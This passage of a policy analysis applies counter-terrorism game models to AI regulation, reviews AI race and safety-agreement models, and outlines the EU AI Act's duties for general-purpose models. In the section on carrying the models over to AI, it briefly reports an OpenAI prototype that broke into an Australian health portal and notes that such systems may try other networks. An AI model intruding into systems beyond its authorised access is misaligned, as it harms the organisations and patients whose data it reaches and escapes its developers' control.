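| Protects both | At once | 9.33 | 9.33 | −108.9 | −108.9 | −217.8 |
| Protects both | A first | 12 | 10 | −112 | −134 | −246 |
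| Protects both | Efficient | 28 | 28 | −196 | −196 | −392 |

Where defence diverts attacks, the leader cuts its effort so that the follower will cut too. Where the measure protects both countries, the leader raises its effort so that the follower will do more. Both countries end up better off than if they had chosen simultaneously, but in each case leadership closes only about a sixth of the gap between the joint cost under simultaneous choice and the efficient joint cost.

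The follower also gains more than the leader. With the protective measure, A gets a net benefit of 112 if it goes first and 134 if it goes second. Each country wants one of them to lead but would prefer it to be the other, so both may wait.

### Why the leader misses the efficient level

Sandler and Siqueira conclude that targeted nations "can never achieve the proper counterterrorism policy through leadership". A short argument shows why.

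The follower, B, chooses last and minimises only its own cost, so a small change from its chosen effort would barely affect that cost. Because B's effort also affects A, slightly more pre-emption by B, or slightly less defence that diverts attacks to A, would lower A's cost while leaving B's almost unchanged. Their joint cost would fall, so the outcome is inefficient.

A self-interested leader adds another error by ignoring how its choice of x affects B's cost. It considers only how x affects its own cost, both directly and through B's response.

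Both errors show up in the protective example, where the leader, A, chose 12 and the follower, B, chose 10. Neither country adds another unit, even though one more from B would raise A's payoff by about 10 and leave B's unchanged at the margin. One more unit from A, with B's effort unchanged, would lower A's payoff by about 2.5 and raise B's by about 9.5.

If the leader minimized the joint cost instead of its own, it would choose about 23.7, and B would respond with about 12.9. The joint benefit would rise to about 302, still well short of 392, because B would still act in its own interest. The leader's own benefit would drop to about 52, less than half of what it gets when both choose at once.

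The argument assumes that countries can vary their efforts by small amounts. If a measure is all or nothing, the follower's choice may happen to be efficient.

### Do attackers behave as the model assumes?

Sandler and Siqueira (2006) assume that defence in one country sends attacks to the other and that pre-emption by one substitutes for pre-emption by the other, without explicitly modelling the terrorists' choices. Das and Roy Chowdhury (2008), in *Deterrence, Preemption and Panic*, argue that these reactions should be derived from what terrorists want and what attacks cost them. In their model, the countries first choose their levels of defence and pre-emption, and the terrorist organization then decides how much effort to put into attacking each country.

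Whether attacks move elsewhere now depends on the organization's costs. If recruits are scarce, each additional attack costs more than the last. Forestalling an attack on a hardened country then frees recruits for use against its neighbour, as Sandler and Siqueira assumed. If the organization instead relies on large shared facilities, whose cost per attack falls as it attacks more, hardening one country makes attacks everywhere more expensive, and the neighbour becomes safer. If each additional attack costs the same, hardening one country does not change the risk to its neighbour.

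The slope is not fixed for pre-emption either, and depends on how much damage each further attack adds. According to Das and Roy Chowdhury's equations, if the first attacks do the most damage and later ones add less, one country's pre-emption encourages the other's. This is because a group that other countries have already weakened does more harm with each unit of effort it has left, so cutting one of those units is worth more. If fear spreads so that each attack makes the next more frightening, pre-emption by one country discourages it in the other, as in the 2006 model.

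In most of their cases, countries pre-empt more and defend less when they cooperate than when they act alone, whichever way the curves slope. Countries acting alone therefore still pre-empt too little, despite the objection. But a leader does not always make this shortage worse, because that result depends on a falling curve.

Defence can still divert attacks abroad when a model lets the terrorists choose their actions. In *Military Aid, Direct Intervention and Counterterrorism* (Garcia-Alonso, Levine and Smith, 2014), the group divides a fixed stock of resources between two countries, so stronger defence at home means more attacks abroad. The leading country can also subsidize the follower's attacks on the group. In the paper's numerical results, the leader intervenes directly only if its own efforts and the follower's are not close substitutes.

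There is evidence that attackers adapt. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2023), in *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies*, report that after airports in the United States and elsewhere installed metal detectors in January 1973, aircraft hijackings fell steeply over the next three years while kidnappings and other hostage-takings rose. After the United States strengthened its embassies, terrorists attacked fewer diplomats inside the grounds and more outside. These are good examples of attackers changing methods or places, but weaker evidence that defence in one country increases attacks in another, which the model depends on.

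The model omits the retaliation that pre-emption can provoke. According to the same overview, after the United States bombed Libya in April 1986, using British airbases, attacks on American and British interests jumped for three months and took about a year to return to normal. If retaliation falls on the country that acted, each country has one more reason to leave pre-emption to others.

### Countries that act alone, and countries that defend cheaply

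Some countries do pre-empt, contrary to the three-way game's prediction. Suppose that terrorists concentrate on A, so that pre-emption by either country is worth 9 to A instead of 4. A now does better by pre-empting than by defending, whatever B does. B still defends, so A's payoff is −1, compared with −2 if it had defended, and B's is 6. The joint payoff is 5, compared with −4 when both defend.

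Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2009), in *The Interplay Between Preemptive and Defensive Counterterrorism Measures*, examine this more fully in a two-stage game, where countries first decide how far to pre-empt and then how far to defend. A country is likely to pre-empt if terrorists prefer to attack it, it has large interests abroad, or it finds defence expensive. A country with long borders can't easily divert attacks to other countries, so it has more to gain from removing the threat. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler see the United States and the United Kingdom after September 2001 as countries likely to pre-empt, and Switzerland and Austria as countries that could leave pre-emption to others. These cases give the model some support, though they were chosen after the fact.

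Pre-emption also reduces wasteful defence. In Sandler and Siqueira's basic model, defence only shifts attacks to other targets, so the efficient amount is zero. Both countries' defensive efforts are proportional to the threat, so if one country's pre-emption halves the threat, both halve their defence.

Reversing the stages lets a country defend heavily at the start in order to leave pre-emption to its neighbour. But the country that finds defence expensive still tends to be the one that pre-empts.

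The 2009 model gives less support to the idea that leadership reduces excessive defence. If the two countries have the same defence costs, their reaction curves are flat at the simultaneous outcome, so a leader has no reason to depart from it. If their costs differ, the result depends on which country leads. Suppose an attack would do 100 in damage, a unit of defence costs 1 for A and 1.5 for B, and the chance of an attack in A equals B's share of total defence.

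| Who leads | A's defence | B's defence | Total | Joint spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 24 | 16 | 40 | 48 |
| A, for whom defence is cheap | 37.5 | 12.5 | 50 | 56.3 |
| B, for whom defence is expensive | 22.2 | 11.1 | 33.3 | 38.9 |

When A leads, it builds up its defences because B will respond by reducing its own. When B leads, it holds back because A will then reduce its defences too. The waste is therefore worse when the country with the cheaper defences leads, contrary to what the 2006 model suggests.

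### Carrying the model over to AI

None of these models extends the analysis of counter-terrorism to AI regulation, and no other established model appears to do so. Applying them to frontier AI is an analogy, and the analogy holds better for some dangers than for others.

Defence can divert harm to other countries only if someone or something picks targets. An AI system that gives dangerous medical advice because of a fault in its training does not look for the least protected country. Sandler and Siqueira note a similar contrast between terrorism and natural disasters, which do not adapt to people's defences. If the diversion cost in the three-way game is zero, mutual defence gives each country 2 instead of −2, the same as mutual pre-emption. A government that protects its hospitals against accidents does not harm other countries. The contrast with terrorism is less sharp for AI systems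 that act on their own. The OpenAI prototype that broke into the Australian health portal did not act out of hostility to Australia, but a system that fails to get into one network may still try another.

Criminals who use AI to break into banks do choose their targets, but stronger defences in one country may not send them to another. They can easily copy attack software and run it against both countries at once. In the terms of Das and Roy Chowdhury, attacking one country then does not make it harder to attack the other, so defending one does not divert attacks to the other. Defence does divert attacks if the criminals run short of something they cannot copy, such as skilled people or computing power.

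Defence against AI-enabled attacks can also protect others. A bank that finds a flaw in widely used software and reports it to the developer helps every other bank that installs the fix. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler consider defence of this kind, which does terrorists some lasting damage as well as deflecting them, and find that it reduces the tendency to defend too much. Where economies depend on the same software and cloud services, the greater risk may be too little defence.

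Developers, unlike training camps, can also move with official permission and investors' money. Suppose A limits large training runs and a company moves its work to B. The danger remains, and A has lost both the company and the power to inspect it. A's pre-emptive rule has then worked like a defensive one, moving the risk without reducing it. It may not even have made A safer, because a system trained in B can reach A over the internet. A condition on sales in A is harder to escape, because the company must meet it wherever it trains, but like a test before release, it may come too late.

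The models also treat pre-emption and defence as separate decisions with separate reaction curves, but a duty to guard model weights is both. If A imposes it, B can relax its own rules because fewer models are stolen, but if thieves turn to B's laboratories instead, B has a reason to tighten them. No one has measured either effect, so the model can't predict whether B will do more or less.

Voters may also influence the mix. Sandler and Siqueira describe research in which governments overspend on visible measures because these win votes. Voters can see guards at a data centre more easily than a long evaluation that leads a developer to quietly change a model.

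The country that most wants to remove a danger may be unable to act at its source, which is often in another country. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler's reasoning implies that India should pre-empt against Lashkar-e-Taiba, a group based in Pakistan, because India is the main target and has many entry points to defend. It does not, because attacking the group in Pakistan could start a nuclear war. Australia has a much milder version of the problem with AI. It can set conditions for companies that operate there, but it cannot send inspectors into a Californian laboratory without American consent.

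The United States appears to have both the power and the incentive to pre-empt, since several of the leading developers are within its jurisdiction and its companies and government offer attackers plenty of targets. Yet its federal order of June 2026 relied on voluntary access to models. One likely reason is that the American government wants its AI companies to flourish, and a rule that slows them down may give a rival country the lead. The counter-terrorism models leave this out, since no target country wants a terrorist group to flourish.

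## Models of AI competition between a front-runner and a laggard

Models of AI competition assume that each country or company wants its own AI to be ahead, a motive that the counter-terrorism models leave out. In these models, "leader" often means the front-runner in technology, which may or may not be the first to regulate.

A rule's effects depend on whether the front-runner or the laggard adopts it first. A front-runner that regulates first slows development of the world's most capable systems and gives up part of its lead. A laggard that regulates first falls further behind, and its rule doesn't affect the most capable systems unless it also binds foreign developers who sell there. Australia would be in the laggard's position, and the United States would be in the front-runner's if it made mandatory what its June 2026 order only requests.

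In the four main models, the players choose how fast to develop AI, when to deploy it or how safe to make it. None of the models has two legislatures acting in turn, but a law is one way for a government to commit its companies to the more cautious choice, so the models can show how a rival would respond to that caution.

### When a laggard gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft that later papers on AI races cite, presents an early model. Two states compete to be the first to make a risky technology work, such as an AI weapon. Each state has a level of knowledge from 1 to 3, which both can see, and some chance of moving up a level after every period. In each period, they choose at the same time whether to wait or deploy, and how powerful a version to deploy. The most powerful version a state can build gives it the best chance of winning, but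 also the greatest chance of causing a disaster that harms both. The reason to wait is that the technology is safe and sure to work at level 3.

The winner gets a payoff of 0, the loser gets −e, and a disaster gives each state −1. Stafford and colleagues call e "enmity". It lies between 0 and 1, so even bitter enemies would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

A simplified calculation shows when a laggard gambles. Suppose it will certainly lose if it waits. Let s be the probability that an attempt ends the race, whether in victory or disaster, and d the probability of disaster alone. Victory saves the laggard e, and disaster makes it worse off by 1 − e, so the attempt is worthwhile if

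e(s − d) > d(1 − e), which simplifies to es > d.

If s = 0.4 and d = 0.11, the laggard deploys when enmity is 0.3 (es = 0.12) and waits when enmity is 0.2 (es = 0.08).

If the laggard catches up, it understands the technology better and can deploy an equally powerful version with a disaster risk of, say, 0.01. It also has an even chance of winning without an attempt, which halves what it stands to gain, so the condition becomes es/2 > d. The laggard now deploys at either level of enmity. At 0.3, catching up cuts the disaster risk of each attempt from 11 percent to 1 percent, but at 0.2, it leads a laggard that had been staying out to start taking 1 percent risks.

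The full model includes the rival's attempts and the chance of learning more, but the product es still determines whether a gap or a tie is more dangerous. Stafford and colleagues prove that, for certain ranges of the other quantities, a gap is more dangerous when es is above a threshold and a tie is more dangerous when es is somewhat below it. When es is very low, both states wait until the technology is safe.

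Under the same inequality, better safety technology can lead a state to take more risk. The laggard with enmity of 0.3 would wait if d were 0.13, but would deploy if research cut d to 0.11. In one of the draft's numerical examples, both states deploy the most powerful version they can whenever its disaster risk is below about 17 percent. Between 17 and 20 percent the laggard stays out, and above 20 percent the front-runner also waits. Below 17 percent, further safety improvements only reduce the danger, because neither state can deploy anything more powerful. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes hold back a small safety advance until they can offer a large one.

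Whether a front-runner should regulate first depends on its rival. A rule that lets the laggard catch up may make a hostile and capable laggard more careful, but it may also draw a less hostile one that had been content to wait into competing. Where several equilibria exist, the draft's results describe the one with the least risk of disaster, so actual states might do worse. In that equilibrium, reducing enmity is the only change that never increases the danger.

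### A front-runner that slows on its own

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries and quantifies what a country loses by slowing down alone. In the first part of the model, the front-runner chooses its pace and the laggard races regardless.

The laggard advances through its own research and by copying. Copying closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so it brings less as the gap narrows. If own research adds a per month and copying closes a share δ of the gap G, the gap behind a halted front-runner shrinks by a + δG per month. Starting from a gap of G₀, the laggard catches up after

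T = ln(1 + u)/δ months, where u = δG₀/a.

Here u is the ratio of the laggard's progress from copying to its progress from its own research when the front-runner halts. If four fifths of the laggard's progress comes from copying, u is 4 and T is about twice the laggard's original delay. A six-month lead then allows a pause of about a year, because the laggard also slows down once it has little left to copy.

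Most of the other figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, the front-runner takes 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe on the way. The laggard starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up if the front-runner halts. Gan also assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that the laggard accumulates safety knowledge at half the front-runner's rate. Gan does not present these illustrative inputs as estimates.

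The table gives the probability that either country causes a catastrophe. The first column of results applies if the danger ends everywhere once one country finishes, perhaps because that country can then protect the rest of the world. The second applies if the danger lasts until both have finished.

| What the front-runner does | Ends with the first | Lasts until both finish |
| --- | --- | --- |
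| Races | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and moves research computing into safety | 29% | 94% |
| Limits capability research to 5% of computing and gives safety 25% | 41% | 86% |
| Caps its own risk in each month | 97% | 99% |
| Uses only older models to do its research | 87% | 97% |

The last two rules slow the front-runner late, when its systems are most capable, so the laggard catches up and two countries run the most dangerous systems instead of one. The pause does much better because it comes early. A regulator who considered only domestic companies would still find the last two rules sensible, because they reduce the probability of a catastrophe from the front-runner's own systems from 75 percent to 65 and 68 percent, respectively.

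Even the pause achieves little if the laggard's danger continues after the front-runner has finished, because the laggard still has to go through the same dangerous stage with less safety knowledge. If the laggard's safety research were as productive as the front-runner's normally is, the pause would lower the probability to 62 percent instead of 94. If the laggard instead kept its slower research but adopted half of the front-runner's safety progress, the probability would be 47 percent. A country that regulates first could therefore do more good by sharing its safety methods than by the pause alone.

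That is consistent with the warning about sharing small safety advances. Safety advances can backfire when a state has been holding back out of fear of disaster, but Gan's laggard is already racing at full speed, so safer methods cannot make it go faster.

### How long two rivals can keep an agreement

In the second part of Gan's paper, the front-runner proposes a level of monitoring, which the laggard can accept or refuse. If the laggard accepts, the two countries decide at the same time whether to pause or secretly advance. In Gan's main example, each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race, before subtracting the cost of monitoring. If one advances while the other stays paused, the first gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. If monitoring reveals the advance in time, the other country ends its pause and both get 1.0.

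If inspectors discover cheating in time with probability p, cheating yields an average payoff of 3.2 − 2.2p. Complying yields at least as much once p reaches about 32 percent, so inspectors need not be nearly infallible. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later catches up faster. Inspectors then have to look harder to find it in time, and neither country will spend more on inspections than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement.

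| Months into the pause | Months the laggard needs to catch up | Payoff after paying for monitoring | Better than racing (1.0)? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 | No |

The agreement stops being worth keeping at month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months. If the countries also commit to equal safety research and verify it, complying becomes more attractive and the date moves to month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring moves the date to month 31.8, after which too little of the planned 36-month pause remains for cheating to succeed. Doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. An agreement is also ruled out from the start if the laggard has as much computing power as the front-runner but is still six months behind, since it could catch up in 4.4 months.

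These dates are less precise than they look. Gan writes that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and on strategic control. The payoffs are also based on milder risks than the scenario's. With the scenario's own risks, racing from the start of the pause carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, and the front-runner would rather keep waiting than restart. Its threat to restart becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement then lasts only until month 10.4.

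Gan also assumes that a laggard gains something lasting by overtaking a paused front-runner. In the calibrated scenario, a laggard that cheats from the first day overtakes the front-runner, but the front-runner restarts on schedule and still finishes first. Overtaking therefore matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself. The direction of Gan's result is more convincing than the dates, because growing computing power makes a secret advance faster under a wide range of his inputs.

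### When rivals hold back without a government

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask whether two firms that care only about profit would voluntarily hold back. Each firm can see the other's capability and change its own speed of development at any moment. Safety research raises a safety threshold for capability at a steady pace, slower than the firms' top speed. While the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's own progress raises its profit, and its rival's progress lowers it by a smaller amount.

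Suppose a firm's own progress at full speed raises its profit by 20 percent a year, and its rival's progress at full speed lowers that profit by 10 percent a year. Suppose also that the safety line rises at half of full speed, firms discount future profits at 20 percent a year, and the risk of disaster is the same anywhere above the line.

Profits grow by 10 percent a year if both firms race and by 5 percent if both keep to the line, or "pace". Racing therefore adds 5 percentage points of growth but risks disaster. When that risk is below 5 percent a year, both firms prefer racing, and lasting restraint is impossible.

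A second cutoff applies when the rival will race whatever happens. By keeping to the line for a while, the front-runner avoids the risk but gives up half of the 20 percent growth that its own progress would bring. The rival's progress harms it either way. When the risk is above 10 percent a year, the front-runner therefore gains by slowing down even alone, so an endless race between the two is no longer an equilibrium.

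Between 5 and 10 percent, both racing and pacing are equilibria. At 6 percent, pacing is worth 6.7 times a year's current profit to each firm, and racing is worth 6.25 times. The firms can still keep racing, because neither gains by slowing down alone.

In general, the cutoffs are (1 − g)(a − b) and (1 − g)a, where a is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, b is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers that profit, and g is the speed of safety progress as a share of full speed. Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, because firms that keep to the line then give up less growth. When the risk rises with the distance above the line, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with an equivalent constant risk.

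In the pacing equilibrium, a laggard races until it catches up with the front-runner. The front-runner may wait, provided safety research is not too far behind, even though the laggard is taking advantage of its restraint, because it expects the laggard to stop racing once they are level.

A laggard gains much less than a front-runner by slowing first. The more capable firm alone determines the risk, so the laggard's restraint does not immediately reduce it. The laggard's restraint also makes the front-runner less willing to wait, because the laggard will take longer to catch up.

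A front-runner could also commit itself too firmly, for example through a law that kept it at the safety line permanently, whatever the laggard did. With a risk of 6 percent, a laggard that had drawn level would then get 6.7 by staying at the line and 9.1 by racing past it. In this model, the laggard stays at the line too because the front-runner can start racing again. A pause that ends if the laggard does not join preserves that incentive, which an unconditional pause removes.

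### Hidden capability

Because companies use some models internally before releasing them, Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between developing a model and deploying it. A model starts to earn profits and create risk only when it is deployed, which is also when the rival learns of it. During the lag, a firm can race unseen, and it keeps the resulting lead even if its rival starts racing as soon as it finds out.

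Applying their formula to the example gives the longest lag at which pacing can still hold:

| Yearly risk above the safety line | Longest lag |
| --- | --- |
| Below 5% | Pacing fails at any lag |
| 5.5% | 8 months |
| 6% | 17 months |
| 8% | 5.6 years |
| 10% or more | Pacing holds at any lag |

Secrecy therefore matters most when the danger is barely large enough to make restraint worthwhile. Giving outside evaluators access to unreleased models would shorten the lag, and Fudenberg and Koh argue that firms can gain by committing to provide such access.

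The model is about firms. The paper suggests that the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, but extending the model to states is an analogy. Governments ought to count lost lives as well as lost profits, which would favour restraint. However, they may value supremacy more than any company values its market share, and they may find it harder to learn what is happening in each other's laboratories.

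### Leaving safety to the next firm

In the models discussed so far, a rival presses on because it wants to win. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) describes something closer to ordinary free riding. A regulator first announces minimum safety levels, and two firms agree how to split their revenue. The upstream firm then builds a general-purpose model to some level of safety. The downstream firm sees that level, adds more safety if it wishes, and adapts the model for a particular use.

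In the paper's simplest example, revenue equals the final level of safety, each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds, and the firms split revenue equally. With no rule, each firm adds 0.25, because adding more would raise its cost by more than its half of the extra revenue.

| Minimum levels | Upstream adds | Final safety | Upstream profit | Downstream profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
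| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the final product | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.60 for the final product | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| 0.50 upstream and 1.00 for the final product | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A minimum of 0.49 lowers safety in this example, even though the firms had already reached 0.50 without it. The upstream firm knows that the downstream firm must now reach 0.49 on its own if necessary and would still make a tiny profit by doing so, so the upstream firm stops spending on safety. Any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers the final level here. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak downstream rule has this effect however the firms divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share. A minimum at or above the unregulated level cannot reduce safety, though the upstream firm may still shift most of the work to the downstream firm.

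The last row shows that rules on both firms can raise both firms' profits along with safety. Each firm bears the whole cost of its own effort but gets only half the revenue, so both do too little. Both would profit if they each did more, but the downstream firm would break a promise to do so once the upstream firm had done its part. Rules that bind both firms make the promise credible.

By analogy, a country whose companies build general-purpose models is upstream, and a country whose hospitals and banks adapt them is downstream. If the downstream country regulates first and binds only its own companies, foreign developers may leave the safety work to those companies. The downstream country could avoid this by also setting conditions for the developers, or by requiring clearly more safety work than the market already provides.

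The analogy has limits. In the model, one regulator can bind both firms, whereas no government can bind every developer abroad. The two firms also share the revenue from a single product, which gives the upstream firm a reason to keep the downstream firm in business. A downstream company also cannot add every kind of safety measure. It can filter a medical chatbot's answers, but it cannot contain a system still being trained abroad.

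### An experiment with people who fall behind

These models assume players who calculate well, but *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports how people behaved in such a race. Its main analysis covers 338 participants in 172 pairs. In each round, a participant chose Safe development, which moved them 1 step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Each Unsafe choice also raised the participant's own risk of a setback, which mattered only if they won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round.

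The experimenters set the maximum risk of a setback at 10, 60 or 90 percent. They had preregistered the prediction that a higher risk would make participants more careful, but Unsafe choices were about equally common at 60 and 90 percent. Participants' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices.

The findings about competition came from later, exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions. The clearest was that participants tended to copy an opponent's unsafe choice. Their odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just done so, which would turn a 50 percent chance into about 65 percent. The effect was statistically significant in both full regression models (p = 0.002 and 0.001).

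The result in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a participant was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by 34 percent in one full model and 27 percent in the other, which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 57 or 56 percent. Only the first estimate was statistically significant, and barely (p = 0.048, compared with p = 0.113 for the second). Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates suggest instead that those ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

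The experiment gives fairly good evidence that people match an opponent's unsafe choices, but only weak evidence that falling behind makes them reckless. Participants who chose Unsafe endangered only their own winnings, whereas in the race models a disaster harms both sides. People might be more or less careful if a mistake also hurt their rival.

### What makes a rival relax or match

The models disagree about how a rival responds largely because they make different assumptions about what it wants and what it can see.

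| Model | Players and order of moves | Rival relaxes or presses on if | Rival holds back too if |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stafford and colleagues | Two states choose at the same time in each period | Enmity is moderate and a narrower gap gives it a reason to deploy | Enmity is low, or it is hostile and catching up lets it use a safer version |
| Gan | Two countries agree on monitoring, then choose at the same time | It can probably overtake before anyone finds out | Timely discovery is likely enough and the other would restart |
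| Fudenberg and Koh | Two firms adjust their speed continuously | Danger is low, progress stays hidden, or the other's restraint is unconditional | Danger is high enough and it expects the other to respond |
| Laufer and colleagues | A regulator moves first, then the upstream firm, then the downstream firm | A weak rule obliges the other firm to supply the safety | Rules bind both firms |

Laufer and colleagues' model is the only one in which the rival does less safety work because someone else now supplies it, as in Varian's theorem. In the race models, the rival keeps racing because it hopes to win. A minister worried about free-riding needs to know whether a domestic rule lets foreign developers leave safety work to companies at home. If the worry is that a rival will keep racing, the minister needs to know whether the rival's progress is visible and whether the domestic rule allows a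 response.

A rival may also match a slowdown only in part. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a companion paper on companies, Gan (2026) calculates that three racing laboratories would cover in 18 months what would take them 69 months under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit. If one laboratory adopts the slower pace alone, the others slow only part of the way, and their response depends on how the commercial prize is divided.

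In Fudenberg and Koh's model, greater danger makes matching more likely because each firm would lose its own profits in a disaster, so a large enough risk restrains it without any threat from the other. But in Gan's agreement game, a secret advance can remain tempting at very high risk, while the country that has kept its word becomes too afraid of a race to respond. A front-runner that regulates first because it thinks a race would be catastrophic may therefore struggle to convince a bolder rival that it would ever race again.

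## The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models

The European Union lags in frontier AI, where American companies build most of the leading models, but it was the first major jurisdiction to write binding safety duties for such models. The duties are part of the AI Act, a 2024 law that also covers many narrower uses of AI, such as software for screening job applicants. They apply to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it trained the model. The EU can therefore regulate the most capable models as long as foreign developers want to sell in Europe and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can make them comply.

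### Which models face the strictest duties

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a rough threshold of 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), or individual arithmetic steps, in training. According to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, developers must document these models, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training data.

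Stricter duties apply to models "with systemic risk", the Act's nearest equivalent to frontier AI. These are models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. Capability is hard to measure, so the law presumes it once training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A common approximation is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the numbers that training adjusts and tokens are the pieces of text the model learns from. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and stays below the threshold. With 400 billion parameters it needs 3.6 × 10²⁵ and crosses it.

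In its answers to questions about the Act, the European Commission put the cost of reaching the threshold in the tens of millions and said that only a handful of companies build models that reach it. The rule is easy to apply because a developer can work out how much computing a model will use before training starts. But a more efficient developer may reach the same capability with less computing, so the Commission can also designate models below the threshold. A developer above the threshold can try to show that its model poses no systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The systemic-risk duties still apply if the model is free for anyone to download.

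### What their developers must do

*Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists four duties for developers of these models. They must evaluate each model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and assess and mitigate systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and protect each model and the hardware it runs on from intruders.

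These phrases are short and general, and the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Independent experts drafted the Code, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Until a European technical standard exists, a developer can use the Code to demonstrate compliance, and one that does not sign has to convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

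A developer following the safety chapter first writes a framework for how it will judge risk and how much it will accept. For each model, it then examines at least four dangers: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If a risk exceeds the level the developer has set, the developer must add safeguards or hold the model back. It reports its reasoning to the AI Office when it releases the model.

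| Duty | Detail in the Code | Whom it protects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluation | Outside evaluators as well as the developer's own, with some exceptions | Everyone, if it happens before release |
| Risk mitigation | Levels of acceptable risk, fixed in advance | Everyone, if the safeguards apply worldwide |
| Incident reporting | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Mainly the EU |
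| Security | Protection against outside thieves and disloyal staff | Everyone, though thieves may turn to another laboratory |

Evaluation and mitigation are therefore pre-emptive, and security largely is too. Incident reporting comes after the harm, but it can prevent the same harm from happening again if the developer then fixes the model everywhere it is used.

The Act has two gaps as a pre-emptive law. The Commission does not license models, so a developer can release one without waiting for approval. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release on the market. The OpenAI prototype that broke into the Australian health portal was at that stage. However, Article 55 covers risks from a model's development, and Commission guidelines count the main training run as part of a model's life. The AI Office could therefore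 ask about an early version of a model intended for the European market. It would have a weaker legal basis for asking about a prototype that the company never meant to sell.

Article 55 makes the information that developers hand over, including trade secrets, confidential. So a government that waits to learn from Europe's experience will see the Code and any published summaries, but not the test results that the Commission sees.

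### From adoption to enforcement

| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act, with no specific duties for general-purpose models |
| 13 June 2024 | The European Parliament and the member states' Council sign it |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models start |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce them |
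| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models already on the market before August 2025 |

For a year, developers had duties that the Commission could not enforce. Since then, it has been able to request documents, test models itself, order corrections and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The percentage sets the maximum for any developer with a turnover above €500 million, so one with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million. The Commission can fine a developer for breaking the rules intentionally or negligently, for withholding information, for ignoring an order, or for refusing access to a model. When it sets the amount, it must consider any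 commitments the developer made under the Code.

Some uses of AI carry a higher maximum fine. The maximum for generating sexual images of people without their consent is 7 percent or €35 million, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

### Five conditions for a Brussels effect

After the EU required a common charging socket for phones, Apple adopted it worldwide because making one phone for all markets is cheaper than making two. This is an example of the de facto Brussels effect, in which companies apply EU rules outside the EU as well. Anu Bradford, the legal scholar who named the effect, gives five conditions for it: a large market, the capacity to regulate, strict standards, inelastic targets (ones that can't easily move to another jurisdiction) and non-divisible products (ones that are impractical or too expensive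 to vary by market). Frontier models meet some of these conditions much better than others.

The EU has about 450 million people and many businesses that buy AI services, so a developer that left would lose customers to its rivals.

Regulatory capacity is weaker. In September 2026 the Commission was still building secure facilities for testing advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). In an open letter to European leaders that November, summarised in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), The Future Society and other civil society groups complained that the most demanding duties rest on what developers say about themselves. The signatories, who included Stuart Russell and other researchers, asked for the means to check claims about computing power and test results. They want stronger enforcement and so have reason to stress its absence, but the unfinished test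 facilities support their complaint.

Strict standards matter only where companies would otherwise do less. Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks for testing dangerous capabilities in 2023, two years before the duties began, and would probably have done some of what they now do under the Code anyway. The EU adds outside scrutiny, deadlines, the threat of fines and, most importantly, a duty to continue these measures when a company would rather stop.

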